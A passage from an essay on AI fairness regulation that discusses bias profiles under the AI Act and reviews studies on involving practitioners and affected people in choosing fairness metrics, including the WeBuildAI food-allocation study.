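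The objection therefore counts against laws that make a number the final verdict, and supports procedures that produce evidence for someone else to judge. Companies and courts may still treat a completed bias profile as the verdict. Meeting a harmonised standard creates a presumption of compliance only with the AI Act's requirements, so a rejected applicant can still sue under equality law, but a judge may be reluctant to find discrimination in a system that passed every test in an official standard.

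### Bringing other people into the choice

If a company has to justify its metric, it matters who takes part in the decision. Most research on this asks people what would help them and doesn't measure whether the system improves. For *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio, Stark and colleagues developed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners. They found that a checklist could turn improvised work into a regular process and help people who were raising fairness concerns alone. They did not test whether teams that used it built fairer products.

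The evidence on cross-functional teams is similar. Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) held interviews and workshops with 23 practitioners in different roles. Some spent much of their effort explaining fairness to colleagues from other fields, and some attached fairness checks to reviews their company already required, such as privacy reviews. This suggests that a legal duty would help, because an engineer who wants to check for bias could point to it. But the study relied on practitioners' own accounts and did not compare their systems with those of other teams.

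Boufaied and colleagues also did not measure the effect of their recommendation to agree on fairness requirements at the start of a project. A bias profile would require teams to discuss those requirements before testing, which might have helped the fraud-detection team.

The best evidence of an actual improvement comes from *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019), a study with a Pittsburgh charity that collects surplus food and decides which groups should receive it. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each helped build a model of how they would weigh considerations such as distance and need. The final algorithm counted each model's ranking as a vote and recommended the recipients ranked highest overall. Compared with the charity's past decisions, the algorithm's choices sent more food to needier areas without making the trips noticeably longer. Taking part also made the process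 seem fairer to participants.

This shows that affected people can do more than comment on a finished system. But the participants all wanted the food to reach people who needed it, and they knew one another's work. Employers' and applicants' interests conflict more sharply, and a vendor can't consult next year's applicants in advance. It could invite trade unions, disability groups or past applicants, but someone would have to decide how much their votes counted against those of the paying customer.

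Bias profiles could eventually provide better evidence on these questions. If regulators collected the profiles of 50 hiring tools, they could see whether vendors with similar products chose similar metrics, and whether those that consulted applicants set tighter tolerances. They could also check what happened to applicants after the tools were released, which the draft standard recommends but does not require.
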